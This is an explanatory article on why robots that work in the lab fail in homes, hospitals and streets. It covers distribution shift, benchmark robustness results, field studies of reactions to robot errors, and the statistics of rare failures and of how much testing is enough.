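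Brooks's law rests on his experience of selling robots, not on an experiment testing whether people ask different things of the same robot when its body changes. The law is also incomplete. The Roomba looked modest, but it still spread dog feces across people's floors. Owners can tell from a robot's modest appearance which job it does, but not the conditions in which it can do it.

People pressed the emergency button on Lindsey, the museum guide robot, hundreds of times, and some of them may have only wanted to see what it did. Even Brooks seems to have in mind a user who presses the button only when they need to, since he argues that the makers have failed if a customer ever feels that need.

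Demonstration videos can mislead buyers and investors as much as a robot's looks can. Brooks complains that viewers aren't told how general the robot's skill is or how many takes the video required, and that some makers speed up the film or operate the robot by remote control. A robot that succeeds once in ten tries will produce a successful video after ten takes on average. His third law is that a technology needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9 percent of the time, and ten more years for each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. At 99.9 percent, a robot that does a job fifty times a day still fails about once every three weeks.

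The ten-year figure is a rule of thumb. Brooks co-founded a company that makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, so he has a commercial interest in people doubting humanoids, but his point about the missing information still holds. The people in such a video usually know what the robot is about to do, so even an honest video is weak evidence of how the robot will cope with people who don't.

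### People change once the robot arrives

Even developers who avoided all these mistakes and watched a hospital ward for a year before designing a robot for it would miss the behaviour that the robot itself causes. Staff might make way for a new robot for a week and then lose interest. A nurse who has seen it stop for her a hundred times might no longer look before stepping in front of it. Fading novelty and growing trust are both plausible, but only months of use can show how strongly they affect how people behave around a given robot.

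The evidence for workarounds is more concrete. In French Polynesia, Akrich found solar kits with a regulator that cut off the current when the battery ran low, because the designers did not trust users to ration electricity themselves. This tended to happen while people were watching television, and they would phone the electrician. Tired of evening callouts, he fitted a fused circuit that let users bypass the regulator until he could come the next morning. A study of these households before the kits arrived would not have found this workaround, because there was no regulator to bypass.

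Robot owners who lift chairs and cables off the floor before each run are doing something similar, but their workaround helps the machine do what its makers intended. Workarounds that work against the robot will probably appear where it breaks Brooks's second law, that robots must not take away people's agency. He describes hospital robots that wait in front of the lift doors, where everybody needs to pass. Staff in a hurry will find some way to deal with such a robot, and its makers may well never have tested for it.

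### Beyond the robot and beyond any list

Developers cannot foresee some events however well they understand people, because new inventions, unfamiliar places and odd combinations will always turn up. Marron and colleagues add malicious attacks to this list. These are a special problem because attackers look for what the developers did not prepare for, and a determined attacker will look for another gap if the developers close one.

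These arguments rest more on logic than on data. They are hard to dispute when they are about individual events, but weaker when they are about kinds of situations. Engineers who built pavement robots before rental scooters appeared could not have anticipated scooters specifically, but they could have planned for an unfamiliar wheeled object that moves faster than a pedestrian.

Developers may also miss failures because they don't consider everyone around the robot. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2021) argue in *Expect the Unexpected* that unexpected failures can begin with anyone in the network of people around a robot, and that the same people determine how badly a failure ends. A bystander can make a robot freeze or help it past an obstacle, and a company's customer service policy can settle a problem quickly or let it grow. Their example is Maggie, an imaginary 85-year-old whose robot assistant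 breaks down in a shopping mall while carrying her bags. She can neither carry it home nor leave it there. The outcome depends on whether a security guard will store it, whether her daughter can lift it into a car and whether anyone answers the support line. If the robot starts a fire, worried owners of the same model may overwhelm the call centre so that Maggie cannot get through, and shoppers who would normally have helped may keep away.

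Maggie's story is invented, so it shows how such failures could happen, not how often they do. Some real cases resemble it, such as the unanswered support button in Elliot Slade's Waymo and the gallery areas that staff closed with Lindsey still inside. *Failing forward* (Tian, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar lesson from two earlier workshops on robots in real settings. Small oversights in planning or communication often grew into major breakdowns, and people, including members of the research team, were often more to blame than the robot. Testing the robot alone will not find problems of this sort.

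### Lessons that do not travel

Often someone has already encountered the situation. Liang and colleagues, who wrote the deployment checklist, have a combined 42 years of experience with robots outside the laboratory. When they compared notes, they concluded that some failures had been inevitable, but in many cases they would have had "far fewer failures, delays, and setbacks" if they had known what their teammates knew. They blame academic publishing, which gives researchers little reason to write up negative results. Newcomers have to rely on what people in their own laboratory remember, and many groups repeat one another's mistakes.

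Honig and Oron-Gilad write that robot makers seem to put a "perception of perfection" ahead of open communication, which makes it hard to learn how robots fail and what to do about it.

*Failing forward* announced a half-day workshop in Edinburgh in March 2026 for stories that "rarely make it into traditional conference sessions". The organisers held it in person only, because people speak more candidly about failure face to face, and planned to publish contributions with the contributors' consent. That is an understandable compromise, but unpublished stories will not help engineers who weren't there.

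The evidence consists of researchers' own accounts, so the number of failures caused by lost lessons is unknown. Unshared lessons also cannot explain every failure. Serve's robot drove under police tape four years before DoorDash's Dot reached the police operation in Arizona, but even without a competitor's files, DoorDash could have known that a delivery robot might one day meet the police.

### Could they have known?

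Critics conclude from cases like this that "edge case" is often an excuse, and Morrison and Raifman came close to saying so about driverless cars. Marron and colleagues partly support the critics, because they say developers sometimes leave an event out on purpose and count on bystanders to help. An engineer who does this has foreseen the event, so calling it an edge case afterwards hides a choice. The bystanders may never have agreed to help, and the drivers who sat behind stalled Waymos for three hours on the Fourth of July certainly had not.

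Almost anything looks foreseeable once it has happened, an effect psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In experiments, people who know how an episode ended tend to rate that ending as more predictable than people who don't, and they are often unaware of the knowledge's influence on them. A journalist or regulator who reads about a robot's failure is in the same position, and so is anyone who reads a long list of such failures.

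One way to avoid hindsight bias is to look for evidence from before the event. Bijker and Law give an example from civil engineering. In October 1989, an earthquake brought down a double-deck section of the Nimitz Highway in Oakland, California. The collapse was foreseeable, because engineers knew that the concrete pillars had vertical reinforcing rods but no spiral ones, and they feared that the structure might collapse in an earthquake. A lack of funds had delayed proposals to strengthen it.

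By this standard, several of the robots' failures were also foreseeable. Pet waste may have reasonably surprised the makers of the first Roomba, but it was foreseeable after a case went viral in 2016. Police cordons were a known problem for delivery robots from 2022. Waymo expected the Fourth of July crowd but misjudged how it would affect the plan for rescuing stuck cars.

Where no earlier warning exists, it helps to ask whether someone could have counted the situation in ordinary life before the robot arrived. Hotel guests snored before hotels put robots in their rooms, and a day of watching taxis would probably have turned up a door left open. Developers could have found these situations without predicting anything, by watching people who were not trying to use a robot.

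Other failures seem obvious only in retrospect, when each step seems to lead straight to the next. Sydney Thompson, who co-wrote the checklist, ran a robot in a university rotunda in 2025 with the checklist on hand. More people came than expected, so the robot moved around more than it had in any test, and after several hours one of its motors overheated. Beforehand, this was one of a great many possible failures, and a team that prepared for all of them would have had little time left to deploy anything.

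Liang and colleagues estimated that shared knowledge would have spared them many failures. The same caution applies to this estimate, since they made it after the failures and it may be too high. It is still better founded than most complaints that a failure should have been foreseen, because in the cases they have in mind a colleague already knew what to prepare for.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing what will happen with when it will happen. Tian and colleagues classify a flat battery as a predictable failure and a crowd swarming a robot as an unpredictable one. Nobody can predict when a crowd will surround a robot in a public square, but one probably will eventually, and designers need to know only that to plan for it.

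Even a foreseeable problem may be hard to spot from a desk. Akrich admits that before she left Paris, it had not occurred to her that the lighting kit's plugs or its sealed batteries might matter, although she studied such things for a living. She understood their importance only in Africa, where she could see how people used the kits.

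## How does the field differ from the laboratory?

A robot can do much worse in people's homes than in the lab even if the robot hasn't changed. Suppose a household robot puts things away successfully in 99 percent of runs in tidy rooms, 80 percent in cluttered rooms and 30 percent when a child interferes. Its developers test it mostly in tidy rooms, because somebody keeps the lab clear, and no children visit.

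| Situation | Success | Share of lab runs | Share of field runs | Failures per 1,000 lab runs | Failures per 1,000 field runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy room | 99% | 95% | 70% | 9.5 | 7 |
| Cluttered room | 80% | 5% | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Child interfering | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0 | 70 |
| All runs | | 100% | 100% | 19.5 | 117 |

Write P_lab(x) for the probability that a run in the lab presents situation x, and P_field(x) for the same probability in the field. In these terms, distribution shift means that P_lab(x) ≠ P_field(x) for at least some x. If s(x) is the robot's success rate in situation x, its overall success rate is the sum of P(x) × s(x) over all situations:

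- Lab: 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0 × 0.30 = 98.05 percent
- Field: 0.70 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 88.3 percent

Failures are six times as common in the field as in the laboratory. Children are present in only a tenth of field runs, but 60 percent of field failures involve a child. Teaching the robot to cope with children could raise its field score by up to 7 points, but its lab score would not change, so a team that judges its progress by the lab score has no reason to work on the problem.

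If the developers knew how often each situation occurs in homes, they could correct for the clutter by giving their cluttered runs more weight. They could not correct for the child this way, because they have no lab runs with a child and so don't know that the success rate in that situation is 30 percent.

### When the right response changes, or the robot changes the situation

The sum is valid only if a situation calls for the same response everywhere. In the lab, an engineer puts a half-full glass on a table for the robot to clear. In a home, the glass may belong to someone who has gone to answer the door. The camera image x can be identical while the correct response y differs, so P(y | x), the probability that each response is right given the image, has changed. More pictures of glasses won't help, because the robot needs either information about the household or a way to ask.

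A robot also creates some of the situations it meets. People who demonstrate a task to train a policy usually do it well, so the training data contain few examples of how to recover from a mistake. A small error therefore puts the robot in a state that its training hardly covered, which makes another error more likely.

Suppose, as a worst case, that a robot slips with probability ε at each step and never recovers, so that a slip spoils every step after it. Over a task of T steps, the expected number of spoiled steps is roughly εT²/2, as long as εT is small. If the chance of a slip is 1 in 1,000 at each step, a task of 100 steps has about 5 spoiled steps on average and a task of 200 steps has about 19, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of spoiled steps. Real robots sometimes recover, but short lab trials still make a robot look more reliable than it will be on a long job.

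Even a trivial error can spread in this way. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coffee-making robot that dropped a capsule on the floor. It still made the movements for loading the capsule, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. Some visitors tried to help the robot with its mistakes, but it could not recognise their help, and when they did the wrong thing they caused further errors.

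The mix of situations in the field therefore depends partly on the robot. If a software update makes the robot wait longer when someone blocks its path, children may find blocking it more fun. Engineers who had measured the old mix would then have to measure the new one.

### What the lab holds constant

Fauna Robotics, a start-up that Amazon bought in March 2026, trained its robots to get up off the ground by themselves. The skill mostly worked on the range of floors its engineers tried, but none of those was like the textured carpet in one office, where extremely high friction interfered with how the robot got up and moved around. Josh Merel, the company's co-founder, told a panel in New York in June that his team then bought a lot of carpets to find out which were the most troublesome, Manufacturing Dive reports.

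Objects can differ in ways that are even harder to notice. Ultra Robotics spent a couple of weeks testing a robot that sorts packages, and co-founder Oliver Ortlieb says that "everything was perfect". At the customer's site, the robot's suction gripper tore the shipping label off the first package it reached for. Labels take time to stick firmly, and those in the lab had been on their boxes for two to four weeks, so more tests with the same boxes would not have revealed the problem.

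Robots in the lab also get help that nobody counts as part of the robot. Ultra sent out one of its earliest robots without a keyboard, screen or mouse, and then had to rely on the customer for certain resets. In the lab, an engineer would have walked over and restarted the computer. Ultra now attaches all three to every robot it ships.

Light and network connections also tend to be steadier in the lab. A low winter sun may never shine into the test room, and the robot doesn't lose its wireless signal in a lift. The operator has usually used the robot for months, and a colleague stands nearby to catch it or move a chair. Trials are also short, so they can miss slow damage. At a customer of Standard Bots, another company on the panel, an acidic compound ate through the seals that protected the robot. An afternoon's trial might well have ended before the seals failed.

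These anecdotes come from executives who solved the problems and were happy to talk about them, so they are not evidence of how common such surprises are. They do show that the lab and the field may differ in something the developers never thought of as a variable, such as the age of the glue on a label.

### Tests that change the conditions on purpose

Simulation lets researchers change conditions one at a time. Many use LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a can of soup in a basket, to compare *vision-language-action models*. These models are learned policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The best ones succeed in nearly every run when the test resembles the training.

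In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), Fei, Wang and colleagues, a team led from Fudan University, tested ten such models, changing one of seven factors at a time. The success rate of a model called π0 fell from 94.2 percent to 15.8 percent when they moved the camera, and to 6.6 percent when they changed the robot arm's starting position. With the same two changes, OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 and 37.2 percent. New textures on the table and walls lowered its success rate by less than 5 percentage points. The paper calls the changes modest, although some put the camera at up to twice its usual distance.

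Rewording the instruction also did relatively little harm, and OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks even when the researchers removed the instruction altogether. But when they asked for tomato sauce in a scene where the model had learned to pick up alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. During training, the scene alone had apparently been enough to determine the task. This flaw in the lab setup would quickly become apparent in a home, where people can make many different requests at the same kitchen table.

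The team turned these changes into a benchmark of 10,030 tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), a paper on a later model, each kind of change has between 1,076 and 1,601 variants, and an evaluation runs every variant once. With that many simulated runs, the score for each kind of change has a margin of error from chance of about 3 points either way.

Scores have risen quickly since then. Nie, Liu and Wang (2026) report the highest score in the table below in *Teach and Grow*, from tests of their own system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They have a general AI model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, direct the robot's tools and build up a library of skills from a few demonstrations, instead of training a policy for each task. Fei and colleagues ran the tests in the other three columns of scores. The column marked "broader data" shows the same OpenVLA-OFT model after extra training under varied conditions.

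| What changed | Variants | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all task groups | The same, with broader data | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 1,599 | 13.8% | 55.6% | 92.8% | 87.3% |
| Robot's starting position | 1,550 | 6.0% | 21.7% | 30.3% | 90.7% |
| Wording | 1,537 | 58.8% | 81.0% | 85.8% | 96.8% |
| Lighting | 1,142 | 85.0% | 92.7% | 94.9% | 97.3% |
| Background | 1,076 | 81.4% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 97.4% |
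| Image noise | 1,601 | 79.0% | 78.6% | 89.3% | 89.9% |
| Object layout | 1,525 | 68.9% | 68.7% | 77.6% | 87.2% |

A high average can hide a serious weakness. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that scores 98.2 percent under normal conditions and 96.2 percent when the robot starts in a different position, but only 60.9 percent when the camera moves and 58.4 percent when the layout changes. Another model, in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), loses less than 2 points to changes in lighting, background or image noise, but falls to 9.8 percent when the camera moves. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) similarly finds its model robust to changes in how a scene looks, but less so to changes in where things are or what the task is. Success rates may also miss problems in runs that succeed, so *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) examines only those runs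 to check whether altered conditions make the robot's behaviour worse.

The score also depends on which changes the testers choose. π0.5, the successor to π0, scores about 85 percent on Fei and colleagues' benchmark. On a newer one, *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), it falls from 93.3 percent under normal conditions to 66.7 percent when something changes before the task begins. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested 17 policies on eight tasks with 42 kinds of change. Scores for one group of tasks are multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests 60 runs for each kind of change in that group.

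Twenty of these changes happen while the robot is working, as when someone moves the basket. They lowered success by 26.5 points on average. The effect of timing depended on the type of change. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7 percent of runs when the target location for the object changed beforehand, but in only 29.2 percent when it changed midway. With camera changes, it did far better when they came midway. Tests in a room rearranged beforehand are therefore a poor guide to how a robot will handle changes made while it works.

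Success fell further when changes were combined. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times under each pair of changes they studied, and it succeeded less often than the two changes' separate effects would predict. The prediction assumes that the changes do not interact, so if one alone leaves 60 percent of the normal successes and the other leaves 40 percent, both together should leave 24 percent.

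*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger drop. Five policies succeeded in 70 to 88 percent of runs when a container opening had a different shape and in 87 to 99 percent when an object had a new colour, but in only 9 to 13 percent when both changed. This result is somewhat suspect because five quite different policies all scored close to one in eight on a set of eight tasks. The combined change may have made seven of the tasks nearly impossible for any policy, so the 2,000-run tests are better evidence that difficulties compound.

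None of these averages predicts how a robot will do in a home. A benchmark that gives roughly equal weight to seven kinds of change has its own P(x), which is no more like a household's than the lab's was. In a home, the layout of objects will change every day, but a camera fixed to the robot's head may never move relative to the arm. None of the 42 changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds a child or alters friction or mass, so a policy could pass every test and still fail on Fauna's carpet.

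### Homes absent from the training data

A robot in a home it has never entered faces a new floor, new light, new furniture and new objects all at once. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports trials of this kind that the robotics company Physical Intelligence ran on its own model. Wheeled robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. They put dishes in the sink, wiped up spills and made beds, working for 10 to 15 minutes at a stretch.

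Only about 400 hours of the training data came from such robots in real homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including other types of robot, laboratory tasks, and pictures and text from the web. The model first describes a small step in words, such as picking up a plate, and then works out the movements. Training on web data can help it choose the step even if no robot ever performed that step in a similar room.

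This is an advance on robots that work only in the room where they were trained. But Black and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept, and a robot that can clean an unfamiliar kitchen might succeed nine times in ten or only twice in ten. The company also ran the trials itself, so the people giving the instructions presumably knew what the robot could do.

### How people react outside the lab

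In lab studies, people reliably react when a robot makes a mistake. They frown, laugh or say something, and researchers have built programs that use such reactions to detect errors. Stiber and colleagues tested whether people also react this way outside the lab by leaving their coffee robot in the hallway of a university building for about three weeks, six hours a day. The experimenters stayed away except to restock it. They had programmed some mistakes into the robot, such as forgetting the cup, and it made others on its own.

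The field study recorded 39 complete visits by 49 people, who saw 43 errors in total. People reacted to 42 of the errors, so the main lab finding held up. Their reactions were more varied than in the lab, since people in a hallway can do things that a lab study rarely allows. Some walked away or discussed the error with passers-by, and in 44 percent of cases someone physically helped the robot.

Distinguishing reactions to errors from other behaviour was much harder. People smiled at 60 percent of the errors, but they also smiled during 62 percent of the visits when nothing was going wrong, so a program that treated smiles as a sign of trouble would raise many false alarms. Grimaces were more informative because they accompanied 21 percent of errors and never appeared otherwise. In 38 percent of visits, people used their phones outside of errors, so they may have been looking away or reacting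 to a message. Some people also mistook correct behaviour for a fault, for example when the robot deliberately used two cups to protect their fingers from the heat.

People in groups gave useful details aloud about 22 of the 23 errors they saw, while people on their own did so for 3 of 20. Groups also talked far more about unrelated things. A lab study with one participant at a time would miss most of the useful talk and nearly all of the unrelated talk.

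The delay before a reaction averaged about 19 seconds but varied very widely, and by then the robot might already be several steps further on. Of the seven people who came back, five stopped filming the robot and three paid it less attention. This suggests that the novelty wears off, though the sample is tiny.

The study has limits as evidence about the field. Signs stated that visitors who stepped over a taped line would be recorded. The results also leave out people who approached the robot but left without ordering, who may have reacted differently from those who stayed for their coffee. The people who analysed the videos knew when an error had occurred, which makes it easier to find a reaction to it.

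### Does broader training data close the gap?

More varied training data helps. Fei and colleagues generated more than 20,000 successful simulated runs under varied conditions and trained OpenVLA-OFT on them, which raised its overall score on their benchmark from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. As the table shows, this almost solved the moving-camera problem but helped little with an unfamiliar starting position.

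*LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports a larger gain from a smaller experiment. The team trained π0.5 further on 800 runs with altered conditions and 800 ordinary ones. On tasks left out of this extra training, its average success rate under five types of change rose from 47.9 to 70.1 percent. More than two thirds of the gain came from tests with obstacles in the robot's path, where success rose from 19.8 to 96.3 percent. With the camera out of alignment, the success rate was still only 20.8 percent.

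Both experiments were a fairly easy test of the data, because the changes used in training and testing came from the same list. They show that engineers can prepare a policy for a difference they have already named, but they provide much less evidence about differences nobody has listed.

Even Black and colleagues, whose results are among the best arguments for diverse data, write that the variety of the real world "requires more than just scale". They consider it infeasible to collect enough robot data to cover every plausible kitchen, and they hope that knowledge from other sources will fill the gaps. Nie and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that physical conditions occur in many combinations, so data that covers changes in the camera and in the clutter separately does not cover the two together. They have a reason to stress the limits of retraining because they are promoting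 an alternative to it, but the tests with pairs of changes support them on this point.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford thesis (Agia, 2026), starts from the view that demonstrated capability is not enough, because a policy in use will still face open-ended variety, distribution shift and compounding errors. Agia therefore works largely on what surrounds the policy, including monitors that detect when it is about to fail and planners that choose sequences of actions by their chance of success. The thesis treats training as one part of reliability among several, and includes a method that traces a robot's successes and failures back to particular demonstrations so that engineers can select better ones.

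The evidence so far favours Agia's view. Adding 20,000 runs hardly improved performance from the unfamiliar starting position, but *ΔWAM* had little trouble with it even though its developers fine-tuned it only on the standard demonstrations. A better method therefore succeeded where more data had not. More data also can't help a robot work out whose glass is on the table. The states that follow a robot's own errors depend on the finished policy, so engineers cannot collect all of them beforehand.

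Broader data works best on differences that engineers can name and reproduce. For Fauna, these now include carpets, which it bought after its robot had struggled on one.

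## How much testing would it take to meet the rare cases?

Some situations are so rare that a team can test for months and never meet them. The chance of that is easy to calculate.

Suppose a situation comes up r times per hour of robot operation on average, at random moments. Divide t hours of testing into n short slices. The situation has a chance of about rt/n of coming up in each slice, so the chance that it comes up in none of them is (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rt), which is e ≈ 2.718 to the power −rt. The chance of meeting the situation at least once is therefore 1 − exp(−rt).

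If a situation arises once per 100,000 hours, ten test robots that run for 500 hours each, or about three months of working days, will probably miss it. Together they provide 5,000 hours, so rt = 0.05 and the chance of meeting the situation is 1 − exp(−0.05), or 4.9 percent. For a 95 percent chance, they would have to run day and night for almost three and a half years. After release, 10,000 robots that each run for an hour a day accumulate 10,000 hours daily, so one of them meets the situation about every ten days.

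The formula is well known in software engineering. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, derive it for computer programs by multiplying the chance of failure per input by the number of inputs per hour. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

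Real events often come in bunches. A robotaxi may encounter no fireworks for months and then dozens in one evening. A test that doesn't include that evening will miss all of them, so the formula overstates what a short test will find for such events.

### What a clean record is worth

Suppose the ten robots complete their 5,000 hours without a failure. Their true failure rate could still be well above zero, because robots that fail at a rate of r per hour have a probability of exp(−rt) of completing t hours without a failure. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, that probability falls to 5 percent when rt = 3. Statisticians therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below 3/t, a result called the *rule of three*.

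Under the rule, 5,000 hours of testing without a failure supports only the claim that the robot fails less than once per 1,667 hours. If 10,000 robots failed at that rate and each ran for an hour a day, the fleet would average six failures a day. If the test had included one failure, the claim would weaken to less than about one failure per 1,050 hours.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance that driverless cars would have to cover without a death to show that their rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury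 would be enough to show the same for injuries.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. That would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The software researcher Derek Jones calls the 400-year figure "just silly" in a mailing-list exchange quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025). He asks why the calculation assumes only a hundred cars, when 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, answers that Kalra and Paddock ask what a company can show before it puts a vehicle into mass use, and a fleet of 100,000 is already in mass use.

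Jones is right about how fast a fleet accumulates miles. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are close to the distance in Kalra and Paddock's first calculation. But Strigini's argument about testing is stronger, because Waymo drove most of those miles as a working taxi service among people who had not volunteered for a trial.

Both calculations also assume that the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. Chambers holds that changing a single line of code, or one number in a neural network, invalidates claims based on earlier safe operation. Taken literally, this would mean that no regularly updated product could build up a safety record. It is hard to say how much of the old record should count after an update, and companies have an interest in counting all of it.

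Strigini had made a more general version of the argument decades earlier, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half. After 5,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 5,000, which a fleet of 10,000 robots would accumulate in half an hour.

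An observer who already has good reasons to trust the design can claim more, but the confidence comes mainly from those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who has tested a system for a thousand hours can justify claiming a median time to failure of a million hours only if they more or less believed that figure before the test began.

The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* to correct readers who took the earlier paper to set fixed numerical limits. Since that earlier paper, cheaper computers have made much longer simulated tests affordable, although people then have to trust the simulation.

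### Why repairing each failure can stall

Developers fix the failures they find, so a long test should improve the robot. How much it improves depends on how the failures are distributed across kinds of situations.

Suppose a robot fails in 1,000 kinds of situation, each of which arises once per 100,000 hours on average. Together they cause one failure per 100 hours. In 5,000 hours of testing, each kind has a 4.9 percent chance of appearing, so about 49 kinds appear. If the engineers fix all 49 perfectly, 951 remain, and the robot fails once per 105 hours.

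If the same total came from only ten kinds, each would happen once per 1,000 hours, and the same test would reveal nearly all of them.

| | 1,000 rare kinds | 10 more common kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Each kind arises once per | 100,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Failure rate before repairs | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 100 hours |
| Failures in 5,000 hours, if repairs wait until the end | about 50 | about 50 |
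| Kinds that appear | about 49 | 9.9 on average |
| Average failure rate after repairs | 1 per 105 hours | 1 per 15,000 hours |

Both teams see about 50 failures and do careful work, but one team's robot ends up almost 150 times as reliable as the other's.

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) gives a larger version for cars and calls the problem the "heavy tail testing ceiling". Suppose a car meets an unsafe surprise every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, the developers see each about ten times and, with luck, can fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, they see only about 1 percent of them, and fixing those perfectly increases the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. In the abstract of his paper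 *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman concludes that having so many rare kinds of surprise could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the car and fixing each failure as it appears.

These numbers were invented to make the contrast as sharp as possible. In real products some faults show up often and others hardly ever, so testing brings large gains at first and smaller ones later. Butler and Finelli reproduce results from an experiment in which programmers removed faults from a program one at a time. The first two repairs cut the program's chance of failing on a given input from 98 percent to 0.26 percent, and three more lowered it only to 0.08 percent.

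Littlewood and Strigini found a similar pattern in failure data from a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running, so repairing one would make no noticeable difference.

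All these calculations optimistically assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one, and that engineers can gain confidence that it hasn't only by running the program for another long period. Some repairs to robots have also failed.

A large fleet can get past this ceiling. If there are 1,000 equally rare kinds of situation, robots would encounter half of them in about 69,000 hours of operation, which a fleet of 10,000 completes within a week. A company that releases its robot early can learn quickly this way, but the failures happen to its customers. If some kinds are a hundred or a thousand times rarer still, as in a long tail, the fleet too will reach a point where its discoveries hardly lower the failure rate.

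### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers who have logged 50 failures don't know whether their robot can fail in ten ways or 1,000. They can get a good idea by counting the kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once.

If the log contains N events, and n₁ of them are the only one of their kind, then the chance that the next event will be of a new kind is roughly n₁/N. Statisticians call this the *Good–Turing estimate*. If we removed one event from the log at random and treated it as the next to occur, it would be of a new kind only if no other event in the log were of its kind. The chance of picking such an event is n₁/N.

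In the example with 1,000 kinds, about 47 or 48 of the 50 failures would each be the only one of its kind, so the estimate is about 95 percent. The true figure is also 95 percent, because 951 of the 1,000 equally frequent kinds are still unseen. In the example with ten kinds, most kinds would have appeared several times, and the estimate would usually be zero.

A team can also use the estimate to predict how much repairs will help before spending months on them. If the robot fails once per 100 hours and 95 percent of its next failures will be new, then even perfect repairs to everything in the log will leave it failing once per 105 hours. With only 50 events the estimate is rough, but it is accurate enough to distinguish 95 percent from nearly zero.

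The estimate depends heavily on how people sort the events. The log of Lindsey, the museum guide, has seven types of failure, and even the least common occurred 44 times. Taken at face value, these counts give an estimate of zero, which would mean that no new situations remain. But the bumper entries alone include both a child's shove and a knock from a tourist's rucksack. If the researchers had recorded every visitor's exact movements, no two events would match, and the estimate would be 100 percent. Sorting situations by the response they call for avoids both extremes, although two engineers may still disagree about whether the shove and the knock need different responses.

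The estimate also depends on the environment staying the same. A log from a summer in Phoenix is little help in predicting what happens during a winter in Chicago, and a log that ends before rental scooters arrive has no record of them. Clustered events also make the estimate less reliable. If forty cars get stuck at the same fireworks display, the log shows that kind of event forty times, although the company has met it on only one evening. It would be safer to count that evening once.

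Even a good estimate covers only what the robot or its makers recorded. It gives the chance that something new will happen but not how bad it will be, so a low figure may reassure the makers of a vacuum cleaner more than the makers of a car.

### Why rare events are hard to learn from

A team that has recorded a rare event still has to teach the robot to handle it. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that rarity causes a separate problem during training, because of how neural networks learn.

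At each small step of training, the training program takes a batch of examples, works out how to adjust the network to do better on each one, and averages these adjustments. Mathematicians call the resulting direction of change the *gradient*, and the average from one batch is only an estimate of the best direction.

Suppose one example in a million shows something dangerous and each batch contains 1,000 examples. Then about 999 batches in every 1,000 contain no danger. If the network already handles ordinary examples well, the adjustments it makes in response to them cancel out over many batches, but not exactly within each one. The network therefore keeps shifting slightly in random directions, and the occasional useful adjustment is lost among these shifts.

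Liu and Feng prove that if a share q of the examples is safety-critical, a gradient estimated from all examples has at least 1/q times the variance of one that leaves out the ordinary examples' contributions. If one example in a million is safety-critical, the variance is at least a million times as large, and the typical random error is at least a thousand times as large. Reducing that error a thousandfold by collecting more of the same data takes a million times as many examples.

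The proof requires that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average and that the typical size of an adjustment be unrelated to danger. Liu and Feng say neither condition has to hold exactly. But the first condition fits poorly when a car is learning to stay in its lane, because ordinary driving teaches it a lot. The condition fits better when the car can already drive and its developers want to remove the last dangerous mistakes.

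One remedy is to train only on dangerous examples, but someone has to find them first. Liu and Feng (2022) warn in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that the network needs both crashes and near misses, so that it learns from failures and successful escapes. Both become rarer as the car improves.

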